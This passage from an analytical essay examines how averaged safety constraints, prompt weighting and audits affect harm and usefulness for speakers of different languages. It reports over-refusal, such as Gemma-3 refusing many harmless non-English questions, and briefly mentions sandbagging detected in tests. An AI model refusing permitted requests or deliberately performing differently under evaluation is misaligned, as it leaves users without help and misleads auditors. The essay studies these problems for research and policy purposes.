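The rates for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 are also well below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version, even on these questions. For these two models, the safety-trained version had a smaller advantage outside English. The editing may have damaged the copies, which would lower their win rates. Gemma's copy scored worse on ordinary tasks, by 2.5 points in English and by 3.0 to 4.8 points in the other five languages. Greater damage outside English should have made the copy lose more often there, but it lost less often, so the damage can't explain the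 gap.

Some of the gap comes from outright refusals. On the dataset with the most dangerous-looking questions, Gemma-3 refused 22% of harmless questions in English, 33% in Korean and 53% in Vietnamese. Refusals explained much less of the gap on the other two datasets, where the safety-trained model often answered but gave fewer practical details. On 300 everyday questions that don't look dangerous, the gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Safety training therefore seems to be the main cause of the gap for both models.

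The researchers also describe a "double penalty", in which speakers of a language lose more usefulness and get weaker protection. They measure protection as the difference in the rate of unsafe responses between the safety-trained model and its edited copy. This measure can be misleading. By this measure, Qwen2.5 gives weaker protection in Thai than in English, even though 3.2% of its Thai responses to the MultiJail prompts were unsafe, compared with 6.7% in English. Its edited copy was also less harmful in Thai, so there was less room for improvement.

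The unsafe-response rates show a more limited problem. Llama-3.3 gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of English prompts, 15.2% of Arabic ones and 16.2% of Vietnamese ones. This is a clear safety gap, but the extra loss of usefulness in Arabic and Vietnamese was under 5 points. Gemma-3 had the largest usefulness gap, but its unsafe-response rate in every other language was at most 3 points above the English rate. No model had large gaps in both safety and usefulness.

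Since the companies' training data is secret, the researchers also trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They then trained one on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. On harmless questions, the version without safety data won 58% of comparisons in English and an average of 42% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. English-only safety training reduced usefulness mainly in English. The researchers ran this experiment to check their use of edited copies, and the results broadly match those for the released Qwen3 model. The results also make it less likely that English-centred safety data alone explains the opposite pattern in Gemma-3.

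The judge seems reasonably reliable. Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, compared about 100 pairs of answers. When both the judge and the speaker picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time. Nobody did the same check in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

### Different causes, identical gaps

None of these tests can show that an averaged constraint caused a gap. Suppose a released model gives harmful answers to 1% of English prompts and 20% of Zulu prompts. At least three training histories could produce these rates:

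- The developer limited average harm, and one multiplier for all prompts left most of the remaining harm in Zulu.
- The developer's safety data contained no Zulu, and refusals learned in English carried over only partly.
- The developer set a separate limit of 5% for each language, but the cost model detected only a quarter of the harm in Zulu, so the measured rate was exactly 5%.

A worst-group constraint could help in the first case. In the second, it would be useless until the developer collected Zulu prompts. In the third, the developer already had a worst-group constraint and needed a better cost model.

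Safeguards outside the model can also make test results harder to interpret. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If such safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, users would see a gap that didn't come from the model's training. The four studies all tested older models, so their figures may not apply to this one.

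The results for Grok are also hard to explain by averaging alone. English probably makes up a large share of most developers' prompts, so a limit on average harm should restrain harm in English more than in Bengali. A high rate in English could still occur if the limit was loose or the developer didn't use one, but we can't tell from the responses which explanation is correct.

A direct test would need two models that differ only in the type of constraint. Researchers could start from the same model and use the same prompts and cost model, then train one copy under an averaged constraint and the other under a worst-group constraint. They would adjust the limits until both copies had the same overall harm rate, then compare them language by language. If the copy with the averaged constraint had a higher harm rate in the smaller languages, the type of constraint would be the cause. Yoon and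 colleagues' pair of Qwen3 models, which differ only in a quarter of their training data, took eight graphics processors to train. An experiment with reinforcement learning would need more computing power, but it should be feasible for a model of that size.

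## Who chooses the prompts

For every averaged limit, someone has to set each group's share of the prompts. In the four-language example, with harm rates of 1% in A, 2% in B, 10% in C and 40% in D, the model averaged 1.98% and met the 2% limit. If the developer gives each language a quarter of the prompts, the same model averages 13.25% and fails. An average always lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so a developer could get almost any figure from 1% to 40% by changing the shares.

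The table adds a weighting by number of speakers, with invented populations.

| Weighting | Shares of A, B, C and D | Average harm rate | Highest rate in D under a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current traffic | 80%, 14%, 5%, 1% | 1.98% | 100% |
| Population | 40%, 25%, 20%, 15% | 8.9% | 13.3% |
| Equal | 25% each | 13.25% | 8% |

### The case for current traffic

Weighting by traffic means that each kind of prompt counts as often as users send it. This favours the people who already use the model most, and the best argument for it is that it minimises total harm. Suppose the model answers a million prompts a day, and the developer can halve the harm rate in A or D but not both. Halving it in A prevents 4,000 harmful answers a day, and halving it in D prevents 2,000. A developer who weighted languages equally would choose D, because that lowers the equal-weight average by 5 points instead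 of 0.125, but the model would then give 2,000 more harmful answers a day than if the developer had chosen A.

The argument assumes that a harmful answer is equally bad whoever receives it. But at ten prompts a day, a speaker of D gets about four harmful answers daily, while a speaker of A gets one every ten days. If repeated harm to the same person is worse, or if everyone is owed some minimum protection, the total is the wrong thing to minimise. Hashimoto and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. This supports a worst-group limit more directly than it supports any set of weights.

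Another reply is that traffic partly depends on how well the model already serves each language. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations between regular users and Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot in 2024. They sampled up to 250 users per country. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who mainly wrote in English was high relative to the estimated share of people who know English. In Europe and the Americas it was generally lower. Most languages in which models scored below about 65% on a knowledge test appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. African languages, which averaged 41%, were almost absent. The study can't show that poor performance caused the low use, and models have improved since 2024.

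Some people may not use AI at all for the same reason. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, estimate that 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where the main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Differences in income, electricity, internet access and age explain most of this gap. The remaining gap is 2.1 percentage points, so use would be about a fifth higher without the language barrier. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4% to 38%, and two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just include zero. The country classification is also rough, since Chad and Cameroon count as high-resource although many people there speak languages with little text online.

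Taken at face value, an effect of that size would change the weights very little. If D had a fifth more users, its share would rise from 1% to about 1.2% and the average from 1.98% to 2.06%. The model would narrowly exceed the 2% limit, but a model that just met the limit could still answer every prompt in D harmfully. The reply therefore justifies only a small correction to traffic weights, far short of making them equal.

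However, the estimate counts people, whatever language they write in. A Swahili speaker who switches to English still counts as a user, but their prompts add to the English share of the traffic. Swahili speakers who know no English depend on the model's Swahili, and the traffic contains few prompts like theirs.

The loss can also build up over time through the feedback that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, in which badly served users leave and the retrained model then works even less well for their group. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that the average can improve while this happens. If half the speakers of D stopped using the model, the average harm rate would fall from 1.98% to about 1.79% with no change to the model. The lower rate would still be correct for current harm, because people who have left get no harmful answers, but it would leave out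 the benefits they have lost and the harm they would face if they came back.

### Population, equal weights, severity and hard prompts

Weighting by population favours languages with many speakers and few current users. A developer who intends to serve the whole world has a good reason to use it, since a new group's first users are exposed to harm before they show up in traffic data. The choice makes a large difference for English. Misra and colleagues note that English accounts for nearly half of all web content but is the native language of only 5.1% of people. Population weights are rough, though, because reliable figures on second-language speakers are often missing, and they still give small languages little weight in the average.

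Equal weights favour small languages. The argument for equal weights is that people shouldn't get less protection because few others speak their language. But the protection weakens with every language the developer adds. Under a 2% limit on the average, the rate in any one language can reach 8% with four languages, 20% with ten and 100% with fifty.

An equal-weight average also depends heavily on which languages are in it. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, warn that one unsupported language can distort such an average, and that the average is unsuitable for comparing models that support different languages. They reprint harmlessness scores for four models from 2022 and 2023, where higher is safer. Llama-2 had no scores for Arabic or Bengali and averaged 77.5 over the other eight languages. Vicuna averaged 69.3 over all ten, including a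 score of 18.4 in Bengali. Over the eight languages with scores for both models, Vicuna's average would be 78.9, slightly better than Llama-2's.

Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the score for the worst language as well as the average. ChatGPT had the highest average of the four models, at 85.6, but scored 62.6 in its worst language. PaLM-2 averaged 82.2 and scored at least 70.1 in every language.

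A developer can also weight prompts by the severity of the harm they might lead to. This favours people who face the gravest harms, such as users in a crisis. Without these weights, a rude reply counts as much as encouragement to commit suicide. Suppose 1% of prompts concern self-harm and the developer counts each of them 20 times. Their share of the average rises to about 17%, and a 2% limit on the average then allows a harm rate of at most about 12% on these prompts, down from 100%.

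Someone then has to rank the harms, and communities would rank them differently. Sabadin and colleagues observe that the same word can be a slur in one community and an expression of solidarity in another. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which some people in South-East Asia use as an insult for Asians who they think have adopted Western values. A developer who didn't know this would give the insult no weight.

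Finally, developers can fill the distribution with deliberately hard prompts. An attacker looks for a weak point and exploits it repeatedly, so past traffic is a poor guide to future attacks. Ordinary prompts also rarely provoke harmful answers, so they are an inefficient way to train a model to avoid harm. Hard prompts favour the people whom the attacks would hurt, if testers think of those attacks and can write them in the relevant language. The average over these prompts does not measure the rate of harm that any group of users experiences.

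### The mix in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues relied heavily on hard prompts. They divided their prompts into four types: those unrelated to safety, safety prompts the model already handled, safety prompts it didn't yet handle, and red-teaming attacks, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They adjusted the mix at the start of each of the three training rounds.

In the first round, most prompts came from public safety datasets. The model learned to handle most of these during training, so before the second and third rounds the researchers attacked the latest model themselves and added a limited number of prompts that exposed new weaknesses. These included a request for the advantages of restricting access to education and a request for a Python program that would use race to decide whether someone was a good government official.

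This is a sensible way to find failures, but it finds only the ones the team thinks to look for, and the attacks the paper prints are all in English.

Changing the mix of prompts also changes how strict the limit is. Suppose a model answers 4% of safety prompts harmfully and never answers ordinary prompts harmfully. Its average rate of harmful answers is 2% if half the prompts are ordinary and 1% if three-quarters are. In Safe RLHF, red-team prompts first appeared in the second round, when the cost threshold also dropped from 0 to −3. This makes it hard to tell how much stricter each round was than the last.

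The final test has a similar limitation. The 2.45% harm rate after the third round was measured on a set of prompts that the researchers assembled themselves, so it does not estimate how often ordinary users would get harmful answers. The set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, public prompts left out of training, and a tenth of the red-team prompts from each phase. Dai and colleagues released their data, so anyone can count the languages and targeted groups in it.

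### What companies disclose

Large developers disclose much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six model families for answers to ten questions, including how the developers selected the prompts used to collect human preferences.

| Model family | What the documents disclose about selecting prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | For InstructGPT (2022), mainly prompts that customers had submitted, without duplicates or personal data and with a cap per user. Nothing for GPT-4 or later models |
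| Claude (Anthropic) | In early work (2022), crowdworkers wrote prompts as they chatted with the model. Nothing for later models |
| Gemini (Google) | For Gemini 1.5, a general aim of covering safety policies and use cases |
| Llama (Meta) | For Llama 2, annotators wrote the prompts. For Llama 4, classifiers helped to select "high-quality" ones |
| Gemma (Google) | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | For Qwen2, a selection for diversity, complexity and similar qualities, possibly not at every stage of training |

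The early documents give enough detail to infer roughly whose prompts counted. OpenAI used a form of traffic weighting, with a per-user cap that kept heavy users from dominating. Anthropic and Meta let their annotators decide what to ask, so the prompts depended on which annotators they chose. Anthropic's annotators were all in the United States, and 68% were white.

Chalkidis calls prompt selection "under-documented" and finds that most of the available detail concerns models from 2022 and 2023. This may be partly because developers now rely heavily on training data written by models. The survey covers models released up to August 2025, so newer documents may contain more detail. A company that discloses nothing may still have chosen its prompts carefully.

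The documents show that developers treat the mix of prompts as a safety setting. Meta reported experimenting with the ratio of adversarial, borderline and ordinary helpfulness examples for Llama 3 to balance refusals against safety violations. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that the way it recruited outside researchers probably favoured the risks that most concern academics and AI companies. Chalkidis concludes that development teams, acting for their employers, most likely chose the objectives in every project. The documents for half of the projects don't address who chose them.

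Developers also disclose little about which languages their safety work covers. Yong and colleagues looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Of the 24 models with a system report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of those had reports describing safety training and red-teaming in multiple languages. The developers of some of the other 15 may have done this work without reporting it.

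Developers who turn to public research for prompts will find mostly English ones. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main conferences and workshops on language processing. In 2024, 118 safety papers covered only English and 35 covered other languages. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. About half of the English-only papers never named the language studied, so a developer who reused their prompts might not notice that they were limited to English.

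### Drawing raters by lot

One proposal for sharing the choice is based on citizens' assemblies, which select members by lottery so that they resemble the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies this method to the people whose preferences train a model.

An algorithm drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,394 people chatted with language models, scored the answers and gave details about themselves. The panel matched US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. Many panels could meet these quotas, so the algorithm chose one by a lottery that makes the smallest of any person's chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. This keeps people with rare combinations of attributes from having almost no chance of a seat.

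The researchers used the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" trains only on the 145 members' preferences and weights each member equally. The "soft panel" keeps everyone's preferences and weights each person by their chance of selection. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft version's training objective equals the hard version's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw.

They trained Llama models of three sizes and asked each one 3,000 questions. The questions were based on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they fitted the principles. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, answers from training with the hard panel beat those from training on everyone's preferences 61.8% of the time, and answers from training with the soft panel did so 52.0% of the time. Both advantages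 grew with model size.

Better representation may not explain the hard panel's success. If it did, the soft panel should have done about as well, because it represents the average of all possible panels. The particular 145 people may have suited the test. The hard panel also had only a tenth of the data, so training went over each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. When the researchers shortened the training to check part of this, the ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. Repeating the experiment with several panels would settle whether it mattered which people were drawn.

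The test measured agreement with an American public's principles, so it doesn't show whether anyone was safer. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. A panel that mirrors the population has the same drawback as population weights, because a group with 1% of the population gets about 1% of the influence.

### Who rates and who asks

Raters' judgements determine what the reward and cost models learn to score as good or harmful, while the choice of prompts determines how much each group's results count in the average. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers did the rating and the researchers chose the prompts.

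Changing only the raters or only the prompts can leave a group unprotected. Suppose a developer recruits a representative panel of South Africans, including many Zulu speakers, and has them rate answers to English prompts. The cost model may learn their views on harm, but the constraint still doesn't average over any Zulu prompts. If the developer instead adds Zulu prompts and has English speakers rate machine translations of the answers, the average includes Zulu, but the cost model may score the Zulu answers incorrectly.

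Sana and colleagues changed the panel and the prompts together, because people in PRISM wrote their own side of each conversation. The hard panel's advantage could therefore come from different opinions, different prompts or both. To separate them, researchers could have two panels rate the same answers, then have one panel rate answers to two sets of prompts.

### Definitions of harm from affected communities

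Some researchers want affected communities to define harm themselves. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper based on a review of 207 studies, proposes this for speakers of low-resource languages. It also proposes measuring resistance to attacks together with false refusals in each language, so that a model can't look safe by refusing everything.

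A community's own definitions of harm can cover harms that general categories miss. *DisaBench* (2026) sets out 12 categories of harm to disabled people, including advice that is dangerous for someone with a particular disability, encouragement to hide a disability, and worse answers once a user has disclosed one. The 14 categories in Safe RLHF include discrimination and stereotyping, but an annotator using them could easily mark a slightly worse answer as safe. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests safety classifiers against culturally grounded policies in African languages, using an initial dataset from a Google project.

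A definition of harm has little effect on an averaged limit unless the prompts based on it carry enough weight. If a developer added the 175 prompts in *DisaBench* to a collection of 10,000, they would make up 1.7% of the total, and a model could answer all of them harmfully and still meet a 2% limit.

Communities also disagree, both with each other and internally. *Harm is not Universal* (2026), which tested community guidelines for image generators, lists among the unsolved problems how one system can accommodate several communities' definitions of harm alongside the majority's norms. Guidelines also change over time, and many communities have very little data. A government could also claim to speak for a community and define criticism of itself as harm. The position paper on low-resource languages notes that at least 22 countries require automated content moderation, and warns that such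 systems can be used for censorship.

Communities may need fewer separate definitions than these proposals suggest. Sabadin and colleagues hypothesise that harmful behaviour, such as threatening someone, varies less between languages than harmful vocabulary does, but the test sets needed to check this don't exist yet. If they are right, communities could share many definitions and concentrate on the words and situations that differ.

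### Choices that can undo the weights

A developer who adopts fairer weights can cancel their effect with other settings, most obviously the limit itself. With equal weights and a limit of 15%, the four-language model passes, and the harm rate in D could rise to 60%. Traffic weights with a limit of 0.5% would hold D's rate to 50%. Someone who knows the weights but not the limit therefore knows little about how well a group is protected.

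The list of groups matters just as much. If the developer splits A into two dialects and weights the five resulting groups equally, the average falls from 13.25% to 10.8%. If the developer instead leaves A whole and merges C and D into "other languages", the equal-weight average over the three groups is 6%. This assumes that C and D keep their traffic proportions within the merged group, which gives it a harm rate of 15%.

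Robust limits leave similar room for choice, because they still start from the chosen distribution. CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts (α = 5%) is 16% with traffic weights and 40% with equal weights. With traffic weights, raising α to 20% lowers it to 5.9%.

All of these figures depend on the cost model. If the model detects only a quarter of the harm in D, the equal-weight average falls from 13.25% to 5.75%. The people who label its training data therefore have as much influence as those who pick the prompts. For Safe RLHF, about 200 people applied to label the data, and the 70 who qualified had to match the research team's answers at least 90% of the time. Anyone who often disagreed with the team about what counts as harmful was unlikely to become a labeller.

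## How the choice is audited

An auditor can examine a safety limit in two ways. An outcome audit tests the finished model and measures how often each group gets harmful answers. A distribution audit examines the prompts behind the limit and how the developer averaged over them. An outcome audit can show that Zulu speakers get more harmful answers than English speakers, but not why, since different training histories can produce the same results. An auditor needs the developer's records to tell those histories apart. A distribution audit isn't enough by itself either, because a model may be safe in a language that its safety data left out.

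### How many prompts each group needs

Suppose an auditor draws n prompts at random from those a group sends, and the model answers all of them harmlessly. If the model's rate of harmful answers to that group were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^n. That chance is below 5% when r is above about 3/n, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that. To show at this confidence level that a group's rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 prompts with no harmful answers, or 368 with the two-sided formula that Nazeri and colleagues use.

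An auditor who samples from the whole distribution needs about 30,000 prompts to collect 300 from a group that makes up 1% of it. Sampling 300 prompts from each of the four languages in the running example would take only 1,200, but the auditor would have to recognise each group's prompts, which isn't always possible.

A test that allows no harmful answers also fails many models that meet the limit. If a model's true rate of harmful answers for a group is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, it still has a 26% chance of giving at least one in 299 answers and failing. Allowing one or two harmful answers makes the test fairer to the developer, but the auditor then needs more prompts for the same confidence.

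| Test for a rate below 1% | Prompts from each group | Random prompts needed, on average, for a group with a 1% share | Chance that a group passes if its true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, no harmful answers allowed | 299 | 29,900 | 74% |
| One group, one harmful answer allowed | 473 | 47,300 | 92% |
| One group, two harmful answers allowed | 628 | 62,800 | 97% |
| 100 groups, no harmful answers allowed | 757 | 75,700 | 47% |

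The last row accounts for testing many groups. If an auditor tests 100 groups with 299 prompts each, and every group has a harm rate of just over 1%, about five will pass by chance. To be 95% confident that no group passes by mistake, the auditor has to cut each group's chance of a false pass from 5% to 0.05%, which takes 757 prompts per group.

The correction is unnecessary if the model must pass a separate test for every group, because a model that serves one group badly would still have to pass that group's test. But a model with a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% in all 100 groups would almost never pass all the tests with 299 prompts per group. To pass such a model, the auditor would have to allow some harmful answers and use more prompts.

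All these figures assume the prompts are independent. If 300 prompts are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a question alike, a clean result only shows that the rate is below about 10%.

Statistical models can reduce the number of prompts needed to estimate a language model's benchmark score, but estimating a score is different from setting an upper limit on the harm rate. Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted such models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a language model's full score, which could make frequent checks easier. But without the statistical model's assumptions, ten harmless answers only show that the harm rate is below 26%.

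### A judge that misses harm

Few auditors can pay people to read tens of thousands of answers in many languages, so a second AI model usually judges them. The 3/n bound then applies to the rate at which the judge flags answers. Nazeri and colleagues assume a judge that is always right. In the joint exercise by government institutes, the judge missed about half of the unacceptable responses in one Japanese test. If a judge catches half of all harmful answers, 299 unflagged answers show only that the true rate is below about 2%. The auditor needs about 600 to show that it is below 1%, or about 1,200 if the judge catches only a quarter.

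A judge can also make the worse-served group look better. Suppose the true harm rate is 2% in English and 5% in Zulu, and the judge catches 90% of the harm in English but 25% in Zulu. The measured rates are then 1.8% in English and 1.25% in Zulu.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never does harm has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a flag. People can correct false alarms by checking the flagged answers, but to find missed harm they also have to read answers the judge accepted.

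If the judge raises no false alarms, an auditor can estimate the true harm rate by dividing the measured rate by the fraction of harmful answers the judge catches. That fraction is hard to measure for a small group. Suppose native speakers find 20 harmful Zulu answers and the judge caught ten of them. The 95% interval for the fraction runs from 27% to 73%. A measured harm rate of 10% could then mean a true rate from 14% to 37%, even before allowing for chance in the measured rate.

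### What a distribution audit needs

For the distribution audit, the developer has to hand over records that outsiders can't reconstruct by testing the model.

| Record | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Sources of the prompts | Whether a group is missing, and whether its members wrote the prompts or a program translated them |
| Group shares | How high each group's harm rate could go under the limit |
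| Weights in the average | Whether some prompts counted more often than others |
| Threshold | How strict the limit was, and whether it changed during training |
| Cost-model accuracy by group | How much of each group's harm entered the average |
| Results before averaging | Each group's measured rate, and whether low costs in one group cancelled high costs in another |

Leaving out one record can change the conclusion. If language C supplies 500 of 10,000 stored prompts and the limit is 2%, the auditor would calculate from these figures that C's harm rate can't exceed 40%. But if training draws each of the 8,000 prompts in language A three times as often as the others, C's effective share is 500 in 26,000, or 1.9%, and the limit allows a harm rate of 100% in C. If training instead draws all prompts equally often but the cost model detects only half of the harm in C, C's harm rate can reach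 80%.

The threshold can also be meaningless to a reader who doesn't know how the cost model scores typical safe and unsafe answers. In Safe RLHF, for example, the later limit was an average cost of −3, which such a reader can't convert into a rate of harm.

Chalkidis calls the survey of companies' public documents a far from ideal form of audit. The survey's ten questions cover the objectives and who chose them, the annotators, the selection of prompts, and the filtering, volume and publication of the preference data. Even complete answers would not let a reader calculate a group's ceiling, because no question covers group shares, the limit, or the cost model's accuracy for each group.

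Much of this information is numerical, so a developer could give it to an auditor without revealing any user's conversations. The auditor would still need to read a sample of the prompts to check the group labels.

### Ways to pass

Suppose an auditor requires a harm rate of at most 10% in every group, and the developer chooses the groups. The four-language model fails because D's harm rate is 40%. If the developer pools B, C and D as "other languages" and keeps their traffic proportions, the pooled rate is 5.9% and the model passes. The developer could also group users by something unrelated to the problem, such as age. If every age band has the same mix of languages, each band's harm rate is 1.98% and the model passes again.

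Small samples can have the same effect, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a group has a harm rate of 10% and the auditor tests ten of its prompts. If the model fails only when the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is above 2%, it must give at least two harmful answers to fail, and it passes 74% of the time. If the developer instead has to show that the rate is below 2%, ten prompts are never enough. The stricter rule protects small groups, but a developer can't pass until someone has collected enough prompts from each of them.

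A developer who knows the test prompts can also tune a model to them. A model trained on 300 published Zulu prompts may answer all 300 harmlessly but remain unsafe on other Zulu prompts. This can also happen by accident if published prompts end up in the training data.

Auditors can detect tuning to the published prompts by also testing the model on hidden ones. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to none of 300 published prompts but to 15 of 300 hidden prompts of the same kind. If the published prompts had no special influence on the model, the chance that all 15 harmful answers would fall among the hidden prompts would be below one in 30,000.

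Hidden tests lose their value if a developer can retake them. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-prompt test. If the developer submits 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The auditor can limit the number of attempts or use new prompts each time. The prompts can also leak during testing, because an auditor who uses the developer's online service has to send them to the developer's computers.

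Keeping the prompts secret also prevents anyone but the auditor from checking whether they represent Zulu speakers well, so the auditor now makes the choice that the developer made before. The auditor could allow some outside scrutiny by publishing the sources and the number of prompts per group, and by releasing old prompts once they are out of use.

Outside access also addresses the problem that the model under test may behave differently from the one people use. Rivera and colleagues report that their method can detect simple forms of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs differently in a test, and can detect when a company has changed the model behind an online service. Outsiders don't need the developer's permission to test models with published weights, such as the two in the joint exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department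 of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) says one aim of that exercise was a shared way of testing models in many languages. The exercise was an outcome audit, and published weights don't reveal the prompts used to produce them.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a legal standard for a distribution. It requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Developers must identify gaps in the data and look for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. That would cover the feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues studied, in which badly served users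 leave.

Representative data doesn't guarantee protection under an averaged limit. If 1% of the intended users speak D, a developer could call a dataset with 1% of its prompts in D representative, and a 2% limit still wouldn't guarantee D speakers any protection. Article 10's duties to look for bias and fill data gaps would probably help them more. The article sets no minimum share or sample size for any group, and it doesn't require developers to publish the data.

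The article covers only high-risk systems, a category that depends on a system's use and includes many hiring tools but usually not ordinary chatbots. It also doesn't apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), set new start dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

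The same amendment makes some outcome audits easier by allowing developers to process personal data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful biases. This applies to high-risk and other systems, subject to safeguards. Without such data, a developer often can't tell which prompts or results belong to which group.

### The EU code for general-purpose AI

Different duties apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Annex XI* of the Act lists what their developers must document, including what they designed the model to optimise for, how they selected the training and testing data, and how they looked for biases. For the most advanced models, whose risks the Act calls systemic, developers must also document evaluation results and any alignment training.

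A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Alibaba are not on the list, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements another way.

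*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form for this documentation. In one field, the developer describes how it obtained and selected the data, with a recommended length of 300 words. In another, it describes the data's main characteristics, such as subject, geography and language, in about 200 words. The form also has a field for the total number of data points, but none for the number from each group. A developer could fill in the form correctly without stating what fraction of the safety prompts were in Zulu, or what limit applied to the average.

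These fields are for regulators. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, receives the information only on request, may request only what its task strictly requires, and must keep it confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it. Developers must publish a separate summary of their training content, but the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* allows this to consist of a list of the main data collections and a narrative account of other sources.

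*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies only to the most advanced models. It requires developers to give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to systemic risks, describe the tests and scoring, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a group accounts for 1% of the inputs, five samples have about a 5% chance of including any of its prompts. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the evaluation rules don't require developers to report results by language or group.

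The chapter deals with large-scale dangers and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination appears only among the examples that developers must consider when looking for other systemic risks. Frequent harmful answers in one small language might never count as a systemic risk. But if a serious incident occurs, the developer must identify the victim or affected group in its report.

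The provisions on outside evaluators may be more useful to an auditor. Signatories agree to give evaluators test sets, past results and relevant training data, as appropriate for the risk, and the chapter suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Signatories also agree not to store or analyse the evaluators' prompts without permission, which helps keep the tests secret. But signatories don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one they have already judged safe, or if they search and fail to find anyone qualified. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

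### New York's rule for hiring tools

New York City requires results by group, but its rule covers automated hiring and promotion tools, not chatbots. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, requires the auditor to calculate the tool's selection rate for each category of sex, each category of race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor must also calculate each category's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any category. The section sets no minimum impact ratio.

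Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The city added this exclusion after public comments, according to the NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The auditor still has to publish a justification, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

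In the city's worked example, three of the 14 combined categories each make up less than 2% of applicants. One is Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selected seven of the 17 who applied. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the lowest of the 14, so an auditor could leave out the worst result in the table. But the ratio is a poor measure of how the tool treats so small a group, because selecting one more woman would have raised it to about 0.90.

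A developer could also get around a rule of this kind by dividing language C, which has 5% of the prompts, into three dialects with less than 2% each and leaving all three out of the main comparison. Even so, speakers of D would learn more under New York's approach than under the EU code, because their 40% harm rate would still appear in the published results.

The distribution matters in these audits too. In the same example, the auditor uses historical data that the tool's vendor collected from several employers. If one employer's version of the tool rejected most women, the pooled results could hide it. The example also leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race, more than three times the number in the three smallest categories combined. The rule requires auditors to report the number of such people, but not how the tool treated them.

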